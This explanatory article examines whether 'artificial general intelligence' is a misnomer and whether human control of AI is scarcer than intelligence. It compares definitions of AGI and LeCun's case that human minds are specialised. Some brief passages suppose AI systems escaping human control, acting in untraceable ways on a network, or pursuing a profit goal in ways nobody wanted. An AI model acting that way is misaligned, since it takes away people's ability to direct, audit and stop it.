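# Artificial general intelligence as a term: whether it is a misnomer, and whether control is scarcer than intelligence

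## The term AGI and two separate claims about it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a disputed name for artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. Several companies, including OpenAI, have made it their goal. Researchers disagree about what would count as AGI, and some think the name is a misnomer. A separate claim is that control is scarcer than intelligence, where control means people's ability to direct an AI system, find out what it did, and stop or correct it. A person can accept either claim while rejecting the other.

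Most of the systems in dispute today are large language models. Developers train these programs on huge amounts of text to predict the next word, and the trained models can then answer questions, write software and solve mathematical problems. An AI agent is an AI system, often built around such a model, that uses software tools to take actions over many steps. For example, it might search a company's files, edit some code, run it, and try again after an error. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. Alignment is the match between what a system aims at and what its developers or users intend.

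Alignment and control are different properties, though they are easy to confuse. Operators can control a badly aligned agent if they catch it and shut it off in time. A well-aligned agent could do exactly what its users want even if nobody can stop it. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* lists "aligned with human intent" and "subject to human control" as separate requirements.

Capability and generality are also distinct. Capability is what a system can do, and generality is the breadth of tasks it can perform or learn. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026), contrasts pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but general.

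### Where the name came from

The earliest known use of the term is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997). Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, wrote the paper about arms races for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. He feared that self-copying factories run by AI would let rival states build enormous arsenals in as little as a day and would reward whoever struck first. By advanced AGI he meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that can stand in for a human mind at almost any point in an industrial or military operation. They did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain, as long as they could replace people in jobs such as running a mine, piloting an aeroplane or planning a battle.

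Gubrud also discussed control in that paper, though mostly not in the way later writers have. He mentioned the argument that machines will inevitably escape human control, but wrote more about machines that obey. People get tired, make mistakes and resist being sent into senseless wars, and he thought these limits had slowed weapons development during the Cold War. A fully automated war machine, by contrast, "can be ordered into action without delay or resistance", he wrote.

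The phrase did not spread from there. AI researcher Ben Goertzel came to it separately around 2002, when he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about attempts to build broadly capable AI. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too provocative because a program that does one task is also real AI. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who had worked for him and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". In his 2011 blog post *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalled that he hadn't loved the suggestion but had found it better than the others. He learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

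The obvious alternative was "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil favoured. Goertzel thought its opposite, "weak AI", needlessly insulted the builders of systems like Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. He also objected that philosophers already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. The word "general" had a useful link to psychology, where "general intelligence", or the "g factor", is what IQ tests are supposed to measure.

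In the book *Artificial general intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007; Goertzel dates it to 2005) wrote that they were naming a body of work that had never had a name. They distinguished it from ordinary AI research by its explicit aim of engineering general intelligence in the short term. They wanted to contrast it with narrow AI. In *Generative AI vs. AGI*, Goertzel (2023) describes a narrow system as one that works on a specific set of tasks and that people typically have to reprogram or reconfigure if the context changes even a little. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, describes a similar motive in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* She says some researchers thought that their colleagues, busy with games and other single tasks, had lost sight of the field's original goal.

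Goertzel also had a practical motive. In an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, he said that a main goal had been to make it easier to attract money and volunteers to his own projects. He and a collaborator, Bruce Klein, organised a first AGI workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006. He told Muehlhauser that he realised there how many AI researchers had ambitions of this kind but kept quiet about them to protect their reputations. An annual conference series began in 2008.

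In April 2018, ten years after that first conference, OpenAI published a charter that stated its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The charter, which The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) reported at the time, defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), kept the mission but used the abbreviation only twice, compared with twelve times in the charter. But OpenAI did not drop the idea. According to Musser, the company said that AGI may have arrived or become imminent with its model Astra, released on 3 September 2026.

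### False, vague or harmful

Critics of the name make at least three complaints, which are easy to confuse. They may think the name is false, vague, or harmful.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep neural networks who was then at Meta, objected to the term in a talk in Paris in February 2025. According to the transcript in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said that human intelligence is "actually quite specialized", so "calling it AGI is kind of a misnomer". His group preferred "advanced machine intelligence". His objection depends on how specialised human minds are and on how general something must be to count as "general". Goertzel had already conceded in 2011 that "general" is "problematic", because no real system will ever be totally general, but he added that some systems are more general than others. If generality is a matter of degree, like tallness, then his concession doesn't make the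 name false, since a person can be tall without being infinitely tall.

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, complained that the term is vague, telling Scientific American that a regulation to fit all the definitions of AGI would be "simply impossible". OpenAI alone has published two, one in its charter and another in *Our vision for the future of AGI*, which describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". A model that reasons better than people on every subject but acts only when somebody types a question might well meet the second definition, but it would not be highly autonomous, as the charter requires. Usage outside the company varies even more. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who now say "AGI" mean either what he would call superintelligence or something else, such as consciousness.

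Goertzel replies that biologists have no crisp definition of "life", yet they still study viruses, which sit on the boundary. This seems right about research, but it is much less help to somebody drafting a law or a contract, who needs to know whether a particular system counts as AGI and needs other people to reach the same answer.

Another complaint is that the term does harm. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Germany, was working in AI when the term came in, and she told Scientific American that it was "a pejorative". In her view, it arbitrarily divided the field into people doing meaningful work towards AGI and everyone else, whose aims then looked frivolous, although some of that narrow work, such as teaching computers to play games, later helped to advance machine intelligence. She could be right even if the name were accurate and everybody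 agreed on a definition. Mitchell worries more broadly that the terms people use influence how they think about these systems. At the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where AI research began, some participants wanted to call the subject "complex information processing". Scientific American speculates about whether a name like that would have made people slower to treat machines as human or to fear an AI apocalypse, but gives no evidence that it would.

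These faults can occur separately. "Koala bear" is false, since koalas are marsupials, but it isn't vague, because everyone knows which animal it refers to. "Middle-aged" is vague without being false. "Ex-convict" can be true and precise and still make somebody lose a job. The remedy for a false name is a better name, while a vague name needs a definition and could otherwise stay as it is. If a name does harm, a definition may not help, and a new name may pick up the same associations within a few years.

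Critics often make more than one of these complaints at once. The psychologist Alison Gopnik of the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural", and that AGI is little more than "a very good marketing slogan". If the first remark is right, the name is false. What Goertzel said about raising money gives the second some support, but a slogan can be accurate, so the second remark doesn't help show that the term is a misnomer.

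In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including LeCun, complain both that people don't agree on what AGI is and that humans may not be truly general. These complaints are in some tension, because a critic has to know what a name refers to before showing that it misdescribes it. If the meaning is unsettled, the name can be false only relative to a particular definition. Goldfeder and colleagues deal with this by arguing that the concept is flawed "even in its most coherent formulation". This is the right approach, and it means that anyone who calls AGI a misnomer needs to define it.

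### The claim about control

To claim that control is scarcer than intelligence is to say, roughly, that capable AI systems are becoming cheap and plentiful, while people's means of directing them, finding out what they did and stopping them are not growing as fast. If so, the cleverness of the systems is no longer the main limit on the benefit people can safely get from AI. Suppose a software firm has an agent that writes in a night what the staff would write in a month, but only two engineers who can tell whether the result is correct and harmless. A cleverer agent would add little to what the firm can responsibly use, whereas two more such engineers, or a faster way of checking, would add a lot. How many real cases look like this is an empirical question, and nobody can test the claim until "scarcer" has an exact meaning. The claim does not depend on calling the systems AGI.

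### Why neither claim settles the other

Two claims are logically independent if every combination of true and false is possible. Each of the four invented speakers in the grid below holds a different combination.

| | Control is scarcer than intelligence | Control is not scarcer than intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| **AGI is a misnomer** | A hospital manager: "Human minds are bundles of special skills, so 'general' is the wrong word for a machine that matches them. But the machines are good. What I'm short of is doctors with time to check their advice." | A translator: "Nothing is generally intelligent, so the name is wrong. And the software still botches half of what I give it. I can see that at a glance, so I'd pay for better software and not for more supervision." |
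| **AGI is not a misnomer** | A bank's security officer: "'General' means broad, and these agents are broad. They can do nearly anything on our network, and I can't reconstruct what they did last night." | A robotics engineer: "A machine that could learn almost any job would be general in the plain sense. We know how to stop and correct our robots. We don't know how to build one that learns like that." |

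Any of the four may be wrong about the facts, but none of them is inconsistent, because the two claims depend on different things. Renaming every company's goal would not give the hospital more doctors to check the advice, and doubling the number of competent checkers would not change how specialised human minds are.

The two claims are logically independent, but the same evidence may bear on both. For example, someone might argue that AI systems are very strong at some tasks and weak at others that people find easy, and that this unevenness counts against calling them general and also makes their mistakes harder to predict and so harder to catch. Someone else might argue that specialised systems are easier to control because their operators know in advance what they can do. The arguments rely on opposing additional premises about how specialisation affects control, and each premise would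 need its own evidence.

If the real problem is control, AGI may be the wrong goal, or the wrong thing for a government to measure. That doesn't make AGI the wrong name, because the term could still describe the goal accurately.

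## The main definitions of AGI and what each measures

Definitions of AGI differ mainly on whether a system must already do certain tasks or must be able to learn them, and on which tasks count: every task a computer could generate, tasks people can do, or tasks people do for pay.

Small differences in wording can change which machines a definition counts as AGI. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reviews nine earlier definitions. According to the paper, Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel meant a machine that can do the mental tasks people typically can, while Murray Shanahan meant AI that "can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human". A machine that couldn't yet do any of these tasks but could learn them all would meet Shanahan's definition but not Legg and Goertzel's. A program with every ordinary human skill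 written in by hand, and no ability to learn more, would meet Legg and Goertzel's definition but not Shanahan's.

Five definitions cover most of what AGI could mean. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives a formula that adds up an agent's success over every environment a computer could simulate. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as efficiency in learning. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind drew up a grid of levels. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) adapts the tests that psychologists give to people.

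| Definition | Do the tasks now, or learn them? | Which tasks count? |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Either, though nobody could prepare an agent for all of them | All computable environments |
| Chollet | Learn them, from little practice | New tasks within the human range |
| Morris and colleagues | Do most of them now, and also be able to learn new skills | Non-physical tasks that people value |
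| OpenAI's charter | Do them now | Most economically valuable work |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Do them now, with learning as one of the things tested | Mental tasks that well-educated adults can do |

Legg and Hutter's paper and Chollet's paper define intelligence rather than AGI, and neither sets a score at which a system becomes AGI. Both definitions are relevant here as attempts to state precisely what "general" adds to "intelligence".

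Applying all five definitions to an imaginary system, Lethe, makes their differences easier to see. Lethe proves theorems and writes software better than any living person, and it is about as good as a typical skilled worker at most other desk work. It can follow a long explanation in the morning and use it all afternoon, but at midnight it resets to its original state and loses everything it learned that day.

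### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter condensed about 70 published definitions into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then defined each part mathematically.

In their set-up, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number, and the agent replies with an action. The reward replaces an explanation of the goal, much as a trainer who can't explain a trick to a dog gives it a treat for getting it right. The agent's universal intelligence is

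$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V(\pi, \mu)$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
- $\mu$ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
- $E$ is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
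- $V(\pi, \mu)$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.
- $\Sigma$ means that the results for all the environments are added together, and $\Upsilon$ (upsilon) is the total.

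There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. For example, someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test should answer 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next.

Suppose that only three environments exist. The complexities and rewards here are invented, and real environments would need much longer programs.

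| Environment | $K$ | Weight | Chess program's reward | Simple learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press two buttons alternately | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Guess how many heads two tossed coins will show | 5 | 1/32 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Play chess | 10 | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0.05 |

The chess program plays perfectly and does nothing else, so it scores 1/1,024, or about 0.001. The learner scores 0.8/8 + 0.4/32 + 0.05/1,024, or about 0.113, which is roughly 115 times as much, even though it plays chess very badly. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue below a very crude learning program.

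This result depends heavily on the weights. If all three environments counted equally, the learner's lead would fall from 115 times to 1.25 times. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Anyone who shares that objection needs different weights, which may rank the agents differently. Legg and Hutter concede that changing the reference machine can also change which of two agents ranks higher, because a program's length depends on the machine it is written for. They expect this effect to be small for very capable agents.

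Nobody could verify a system's exact score, because no program can calculate $K$ for every environment. Legg and Hutter suggest testing an agent on a random sample of environments instead. Legg and Veness took up the problem in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) and acknowledged that building a practical test this way "is not straightforward". The human score is also unknown. Legg and Hutter wonder whether it might be low compared with that of some learning algorithms, since so much of the brain is specialised for human senses.

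To score Lethe, we can add a fourth environment with a complexity of 6 bits, in which the agent sees a symbol on Monday and earns its reward by repeating it on Tuesday. Lethe earns nothing there and loses 1/64, which is sixteen times what perfect chess would earn. It is hard to say how much of that loss Lethe's mathematics would make up, because the formula weights environments by the length of their description, and an environment with a short description can be very difficult to do well in. Lethe would get a score, but there is no threshold for deciding whether that score counts as AGI.

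The formula treats physical tasks like any others, with a robot's cameras and motors serving as channels for observations and actions. It counts reliability only through the average, so an agent that almost always succeeds but very occasionally does something disastrous may score only slightly lower. The agent acts without waiting for a person to prompt it, but the rewards fix its goal. Legg and Hutter deliberately leave out how much computation the agent uses. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, its smaller brain would not make it more intelligent than the person.

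This is a much wider sense of "general" than the ordinary one. A general hospital, for example, treats most kinds of illness, but nobody expects it to treat every possible one.

### Efficiency at learning

Chollet, then a researcher at Google, thought the field was wrong to measure intelligence by skill at particular tasks. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, so their skill is good evidence that they can learn other things, but a chess program may have no such ability. He argued that with enough training data or built-in knowledge, developers can give a system as much skill at a task as they like, so that skill is little evidence of how the system would cope with anything new.

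He therefore defined the intelligence of a system as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", judged "with respect to priors, experience, and generalization difficulty". Priors are what is built into the system. Experience is the practice it gets, and generalisation difficulty is, roughly, how far the test situations differ from those it practised on. Suppose two systems with the same built-in knowledge learn a card game to the same standard, one after 50 hands and the other after 5 million. By this definition, the system that needed 50 hands is far more intelligent.

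His formal version separates the learner from what it produces. In a training phase, the system practises a task, receives feedback and generates a "skill program". In the evaluation phase, the skill program runs in new situations without the system that made it. If researchers train a neural network to play a video game, the training algorithm is the intelligent system, and the finished network is only the skill program.

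A fair test must also hold priors constant. Chollet proposed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of grid puzzles that assume only four kinds of knowledge that some developmental psychologists consider inborn: objects, agents with goals, small numbers and basic geometry. The puzzles avoid language and even learned symbols such as arrows. Good evidence of intelligence in his sense would be high skill, after little practice, on tasks that neither the system nor its developers had prepared for. This is hard to establish for a language model trained on a vast amount of text, because someone has to work out what that text contained.

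*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of AGI definitions, warns that a test of this kind may end up measuring aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. This objection applies more to ARC than to the definition, which covers any scope of tasks one specifies. One speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) questions the definition itself. The speaker likes Chollet's idea but doubts that everything people mean by intelligence comes down to learning efficiently. The doubt seems reasonable, since many people would see intelligence in an experienced judge who learns slowly but decides wisely.

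Lethe does better by Chollet's definition than one might expect. Its skills in mathematics and coding don't count by themselves, since its developers may have produced them with training data. But its forgetting may not lower its score either. To keep the formalism simple, Chollet assumes that a system starts each new task with only its built-in priors, and Lethe starts every morning that way. Its score would depend on how quickly it learns something unfamiliar within the day. Chollet adds that the set-up could be extended to learning over a lifetime. Lethe's forgetting would then matter a great deal, because earlier learning can speed up later learning, as when a tennis player learns badminton faster.

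ARC contains no physical tasks, although the definition could include them. Skill is an average over many evaluations, so it hides rare failures, as Legg and Hutter's expected reward does. The definition also omits autonomy. Chollet does not try to model why a system would pursue a goal, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that his definition leaves open whether doing tasks on request would be enough.

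Chollet uses "general" in close to its ordinary sense. He ties generality to a scope and takes human abilities as the reference for general AI. Goldfeder and colleagues' complaint that humans may not be general applies to this choice. Chollet says he is offering a useful definition, not the "one true" definition.

### Levels of performance and breadth

Morris and colleagues drew six principles for defining AGI from their review. A definition should concern what a system can do, not how it does it, and should cover both breadth and performance. It should include mental tasks and learning but not require physical tasks. A system should qualify if it is able to do the tasks, even if it hasn't been deployed to do them. The tasks should be ones that people value. The definition should also have several levels, so that it describes the path to AGI as well as its end.

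Their grid has two columns, "narrow" for a clearly scoped set of tasks and "general" for a "wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive tasks like learning new skills". The rows are levels of performance. An "Emerging" system equals or slightly exceeds an unskilled person. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, and "Expert" means at least the 90th. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) lists the 99th percentile as the requirement for the next level and outperforming all humans as the requirement for the highest. A system's rating is the level it reaches on most tasks.

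In September 2023 Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging AGI. Those systems were Competent at short essays and simple coding but not at most tasks, and no public system was yet a Competent AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had argued that year that such models already were AGI, because they could discuss almost any topic and do a wide range of tasks. Morris and colleagues agreed that breadth was crucial but thought a model's code and mathematics also had to be reliably correct.

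The Competent level is harder to reach than it sounds because it compares systems with skilled adults. A test of English writing, for example, compares a system only with fluent, literate English speakers. Out of a hundred skilled tasks, such as reading X-rays or translating Turkish, one person might beat the median practitioner at four or five. A Competent AGI would have to match or beat the median practitioner in most of the hundred. No human meets this standard, so the level describes something closer to a whole staff of ordinary professionals than to one of them.

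To show that a system meets this definition, researchers would need an agreed list of tasks and scores from skilled people on each. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that no such benchmark existed and that they placed systems only approximately. The list matters because whether a system can do "most" tasks depends on how the tasks are divided. Someone who counts contract law, tax law and family law separately will get a different answer from someone who counts law once.

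On performance alone, Lethe is at least Competent, with Superhuman results in two areas. But the "general" column also requires it to learn new skills, and Lethe can learn a skill by lunchtime but loses it by the next morning. If that counts as learning, Lethe is a Competent AGI. If it doesn't, Lethe has to be classed as "narrow", which is an odd label for a system that can do most desk work. Cases like this support Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's criticism, reported in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), that the grid treats generality as all or nothing. They proposed five levels of generality for AI agents.

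Morris and colleagues think physical ability would make a system more general, but they don't require it for AGI. They treat autonomy separately from the grid, so a system that only answers questions could in principle rate highly. Their reply to Agüera y Arcas and Norvig shows that they care about reliability, but they set no maximum failure rate. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, includes reliability in his definition. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes his requirement of "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence".

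"General" has its ordinary sense here, that of covering most things of a certain kind.

### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous" systems that "outperform humans at ...". The definition uses "most" in place of the name's "general". Altman's principles of April 2026 don't define AGI. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes them as a turn from the distant future towards the present.

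The charter's definition is hard to test, even though economists already measure work, because "most" could refer to hours, jobs or wages. Imagine an economy with 100 hours of paid work, of which 60 go to cooking, caring and building at $10 an hour and 40 to desk work at $30 an hour. A system that outperforms people at all the desk work and nothing else covers 40% of the hours but $1,200 of the $1,800 in wages, or 67%. It would therefore be AGI if "most" refers to wages but not if it refers to hours. The charter doesn't specify which measure to use, which humans the system must outperform, or how much more it may cost than they do. This makes it hard to check OpenAI's suggestion, which Musser reported, that AGI may have arrived with Astra.

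The example also shows why physical work matters much more in this definition than in the others. The charter doesn't exclude it, and much paid work is physical. But Morris and colleagues note that OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021, which suggests to them that the company did not mean to include it. Without physical work, the system has to master a much smaller share of the economy.

Morris and colleagues have two other objections. Some parts of intelligence, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, may have no clear price. Economic value also seems to require deployment, which law or public opinion could prevent even if the system were capable. The second objection is weaker, because a system could outperform people in a trial without anyone hiring it. They have a similar complaint about Mustafa Suleyman's "Modern Turing Test", in which an AI must turn $100,000 into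 $1,000,000 within several months. This test is narrower than OpenAI's definition, and they worry that a system aiming only at profit might pursue it in ways that nobody wanted. Contract definitions based on profit are an even narrower measure of a system, since, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent.

The charter is the only one of the five definitions that explicitly requires autonomy, though it doesn't specify how much autonomy "highly" requires. It doesn't mention reliability either, but a fair test of whether a system outperforms humans would have to count the cost of its mistakes, since expensive mistakes reduce the value of its work.

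Lethe would probably not meet the charter's definition. It could outperform people at any assignment that fits into a day, and if work is counted as separate assignments, it might do a good share of the economy's desk work. But most jobs involve remembering clients, colleagues and what went wrong last month. Someone would also have to brief Lethe every morning, so it would hardly be "highly autonomous". Its owner could instead leave it a diary to read at midnight. If the diary worked well enough for Lethe to outperform human staff unaided, the charter's wording would not rule it out, because the definition concerns results.

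A system that met the charter's definition would be general in roughly the ordinary sense. But the definition measures breadth by the labour market, so it leaves out unpaid work such as raising one's own children and includes whatever work people currently pay for.

### Tests made for people

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Google DeepMind's follow-up to the levels, draws more on psychology and proposes a taxonomy of the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should match. Hendrycks and colleagues had already taken this approach in October 2025, defining AGI as an AI system that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult".

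To make this measurable, they used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of statistical work on ability tests. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities, and those into many narrow ones. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten domains and gave each of them 10% of an "AGI Score", with 100% meaning AGI. Their published scores for two OpenAI models, one from 2023 and one from 2025, were these:

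| Domain (10% each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

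Each domain divides its points differently. Mathematics, for example, gives 2% each for arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus. GPT-4 got full marks for arithmetic, half marks for algebra and probability, and nothing for the rest, which makes 4%. A person assigns the marks using the best tests available at the time. Because the questions aren't fixed, a company can't simply train its model on them. Hendrycks and colleagues also advise rephrasing questions to catch models that have seen similar ones. The disadvantage, which they acknowledge, is that two graders may give the same system different scores.

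The scores are now out of date, but they show what the method measures. GPT-5 scored more than twice as high as GPT-4 overall but still scored zero for storing new memories. In one sample question, the user asks the model to summarize the ending of a draft novel they had shown it the day before.

Lethe would score zero there too, so its total could not exceed 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90% overall and no long-term memory storage would have a kind of "amnesia" that severely limited it, and they recommend publishing the ten scores along with the total. Lethe's strengths in mathematics and programming would add little to its total, because mathematics can earn at most 10%, which GPT-5 had already reached, and programming is not one of the ten domains.

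Developers often make up for a model's lack of memory by feeding it long records of earlier work. Hendrycks and colleagues regard this as a workaround that hides the weakness and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context, so they would probably be unimpressed by the diary as well. But by Morris and colleagues' principle of judging what a system can do, not how, a diary that worked as well as memory would have to count as memory.

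The definition excludes physical skills by design. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory domains from a standard list of sixteen human abilities. The score also gives little weight to reliability. Avoiding invented facts counts for 4% of the score, so a system that constantly made up facts could in principle still reach 96%. Planning counts for 1%, and nothing in the definition requires a system to work for long without supervision. Hendrycks and colleagues have separate names for systems that can sustain themselves, carry out AI research alone or replace human workers, and any of these might come before or after AGI.

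The equal weights are a choice, as the paper acknowledges. The standard for a full score is also a choice, and it requires mastery of everything tested, not just a degree. A deaf historian would lose marks on recognising speech and keeping a beat, and few educated adults would get full marks in all ten domains. The ordinary sense of "general" allows for such gaps, so a system could score below 100%, and therefore fall short of AGI by this test, while being as general as many of the people whose abilities the test is meant to represent.

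## The argument that human intelligence is not general

Most of these definitions measure machines against people. Yann LeCun thinks the name AGI goes wrong at exactly this point, because people aren't general either. He had already said so in several talks and interviews when, in February 2026, he and three co-authors published a full argument. In steps, the case that Goldfeder and colleagues make is roughly this:

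1. People who talk about AGI take human intelligence as their model of generality.
2. Evolution specialised human abilities for the tasks that mattered to survival.
3. People can't see the tasks they can't conceive of, so they mistake their own range for the whole range.
4. Human intelligence is therefore not general, and "general" is a false description of a machine modelled on it.

Although LeCun objects to the term "artificial general intelligence", he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as people in every domain. He says so in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview with Google's James Manyika, where he adds that he expects people still to be "their boss".

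The premise that AGI takes people as its model is true of only some definitions. It is true of Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which refers to a well-educated adult, and LeCun told Manyika that people really mean human-level AI when they say AGI. But Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't mention humans, so LeCun and his co-authors need a separate argument against it. Even a definition that mentions humans may use them only to specify how much breadth is enough, just as engineers measure engines in horsepower without believing that horses are especially powerful.

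The argument also needs the premise that "general" means able to handle nearly every possible task, because a specialised mind could still be a broad one. Most of the dispute is about whether the word does mean that.

### Chess, echolocation and the optic nerve

The best-known evidence for specialisation is Magnus Carlsen, considered by many the greatest chess player in history. If people could adapt to any task, Carlsen would show how well they can adapt to chess. But computers now play far better than he does, and it isn't hard to write a program that beats him. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun said on a podcast in December 2025 that this is because playing well by calculation means exploring a branching tree of moves and replies, and people lack the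 speed and memory for it.

Carlsen's inferiority to chess programs is evidence about how capable human intelligence is, though, not how general it is. A decathlete who would lose all ten events to specialists is still a broader athlete than any of them. Carlsen's inferiority would show that human intelligence isn't general only if doing a task much worse than the best machine meant not really being able to do it. That standard seems too harsh. It implies that if someone wrote a vastly better chess program next year, today's best programs would never really have been able to play chess.

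Echolocation is a better example, because even people who practice it can't do it as well as a bat. Some blind people learn to find their way by clicking their tongues and listening for echoes. But we can't tell from examples of what people do badly whether the range of things they can do is narrow.

Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers struggle with tasks people find easy, such as walking, and do well at tasks people find hard, such as chess. They argue that some tasks come naturally to people because survival required them, whether or not the tasks are simple. The paradox supports the premise about evolution fairly well, and it also means that how hard a task feels is a poor guide to how hard it is. But human abilities can be uneven, as the paradox suggests, and still cover a wide range of tasks.

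LeCun's best argument for specialisation may be an older one, from AI Podcast Clips' *Yann LeCun*, an undated extract from an interview with Lex Fridman. He treats the optic nerve as a million fibres, each either on or off, and imagines cutting it and inserting a device that shuffles the fibres, always in the same way. The brain would receive the same information in a different order. LeCun predicts that even someone who had the device from infancy would never learn to see as well as other people. Neurons in the visual cortex connect mainly to their neighbours, and the shuffle would send neighbouring points of the image to distant parts of the cortex. A learner with no built-in assumptions would learn equally well from either order. This is only a thought experiment, but the reasoning from local wiring is plausible.

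LeCun offered this thought experiment in reply to Fridman, who had just said that people can learn in a great many domains and combine what they learn. They can both be right, because specialised parts can make up a broad whole. You can cook almost anything in a kitchen, although most of its tools do one job. Goldfeder and colleagues say that AI models that send each query to a specialised subset of their parameters "attain breadth" in this way. If they are right, specialised modules can presumably give a brain breadth too.

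### Tasks that people cannot imagine

The premise about unimaginable tasks is meant to explain why people would feel that their intelligence is general even if it isn't. LeCun said at Columbia University in October 2024 that the problems people can imagine are simply the problems they can imagine (Currin, 2024, *Meta’s Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence*).

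He gave Fridman an example from physics. People can measure the pressure, volume and temperature of a box of gas and write an equation that connects them. The positions and movements of all the molecules contain far more information, which physicists lump together as heat or entropy. LeCun thinks there could be strong structure in those movements that people aren't wired to perceive.

This premise is hard to support with examples, because nobody can name a task that people can't conceive of. People can describe every case LeCun mentions, including the gas. The premise can explain why human intelligence would feel general even if it weren't, but it doesn't prove that the feeling is wrong. To prove that, LeCun needs to show that the tasks beyond human reach greatly outnumber those within it, and his arguments for this are mathematical.

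### The No Free Lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem of David Wolpert and William Macready (1997). In their summary, no single learning algorithm works best for every problem. The underlying result is that every method does equally well on cases it hasn't seen, when performance is averaged over all possible problems, counted equally.

Suppose that three points, A, B and C, each have a label, 0 or 1. A learner sees the labels of A and B and has to guess C. One learner, Repeater, always guesses that C has the same label as B. Another, Reverser, always guesses the opposite. There are eight possible labellings:

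| A | B | C | Repeater | Reverser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | right | wrong |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | wrong | right |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | wrong | right |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | right | wrong |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | right | wrong |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | wrong | right |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | wrong | right |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | right | wrong |

Both rules are right in four of the eight labellings, and no other rule could do better. For any given labels of A and B, exactly two labellings are possible, one with C = 0 and one with C = 1, so any guess about C is right in exactly one of them.

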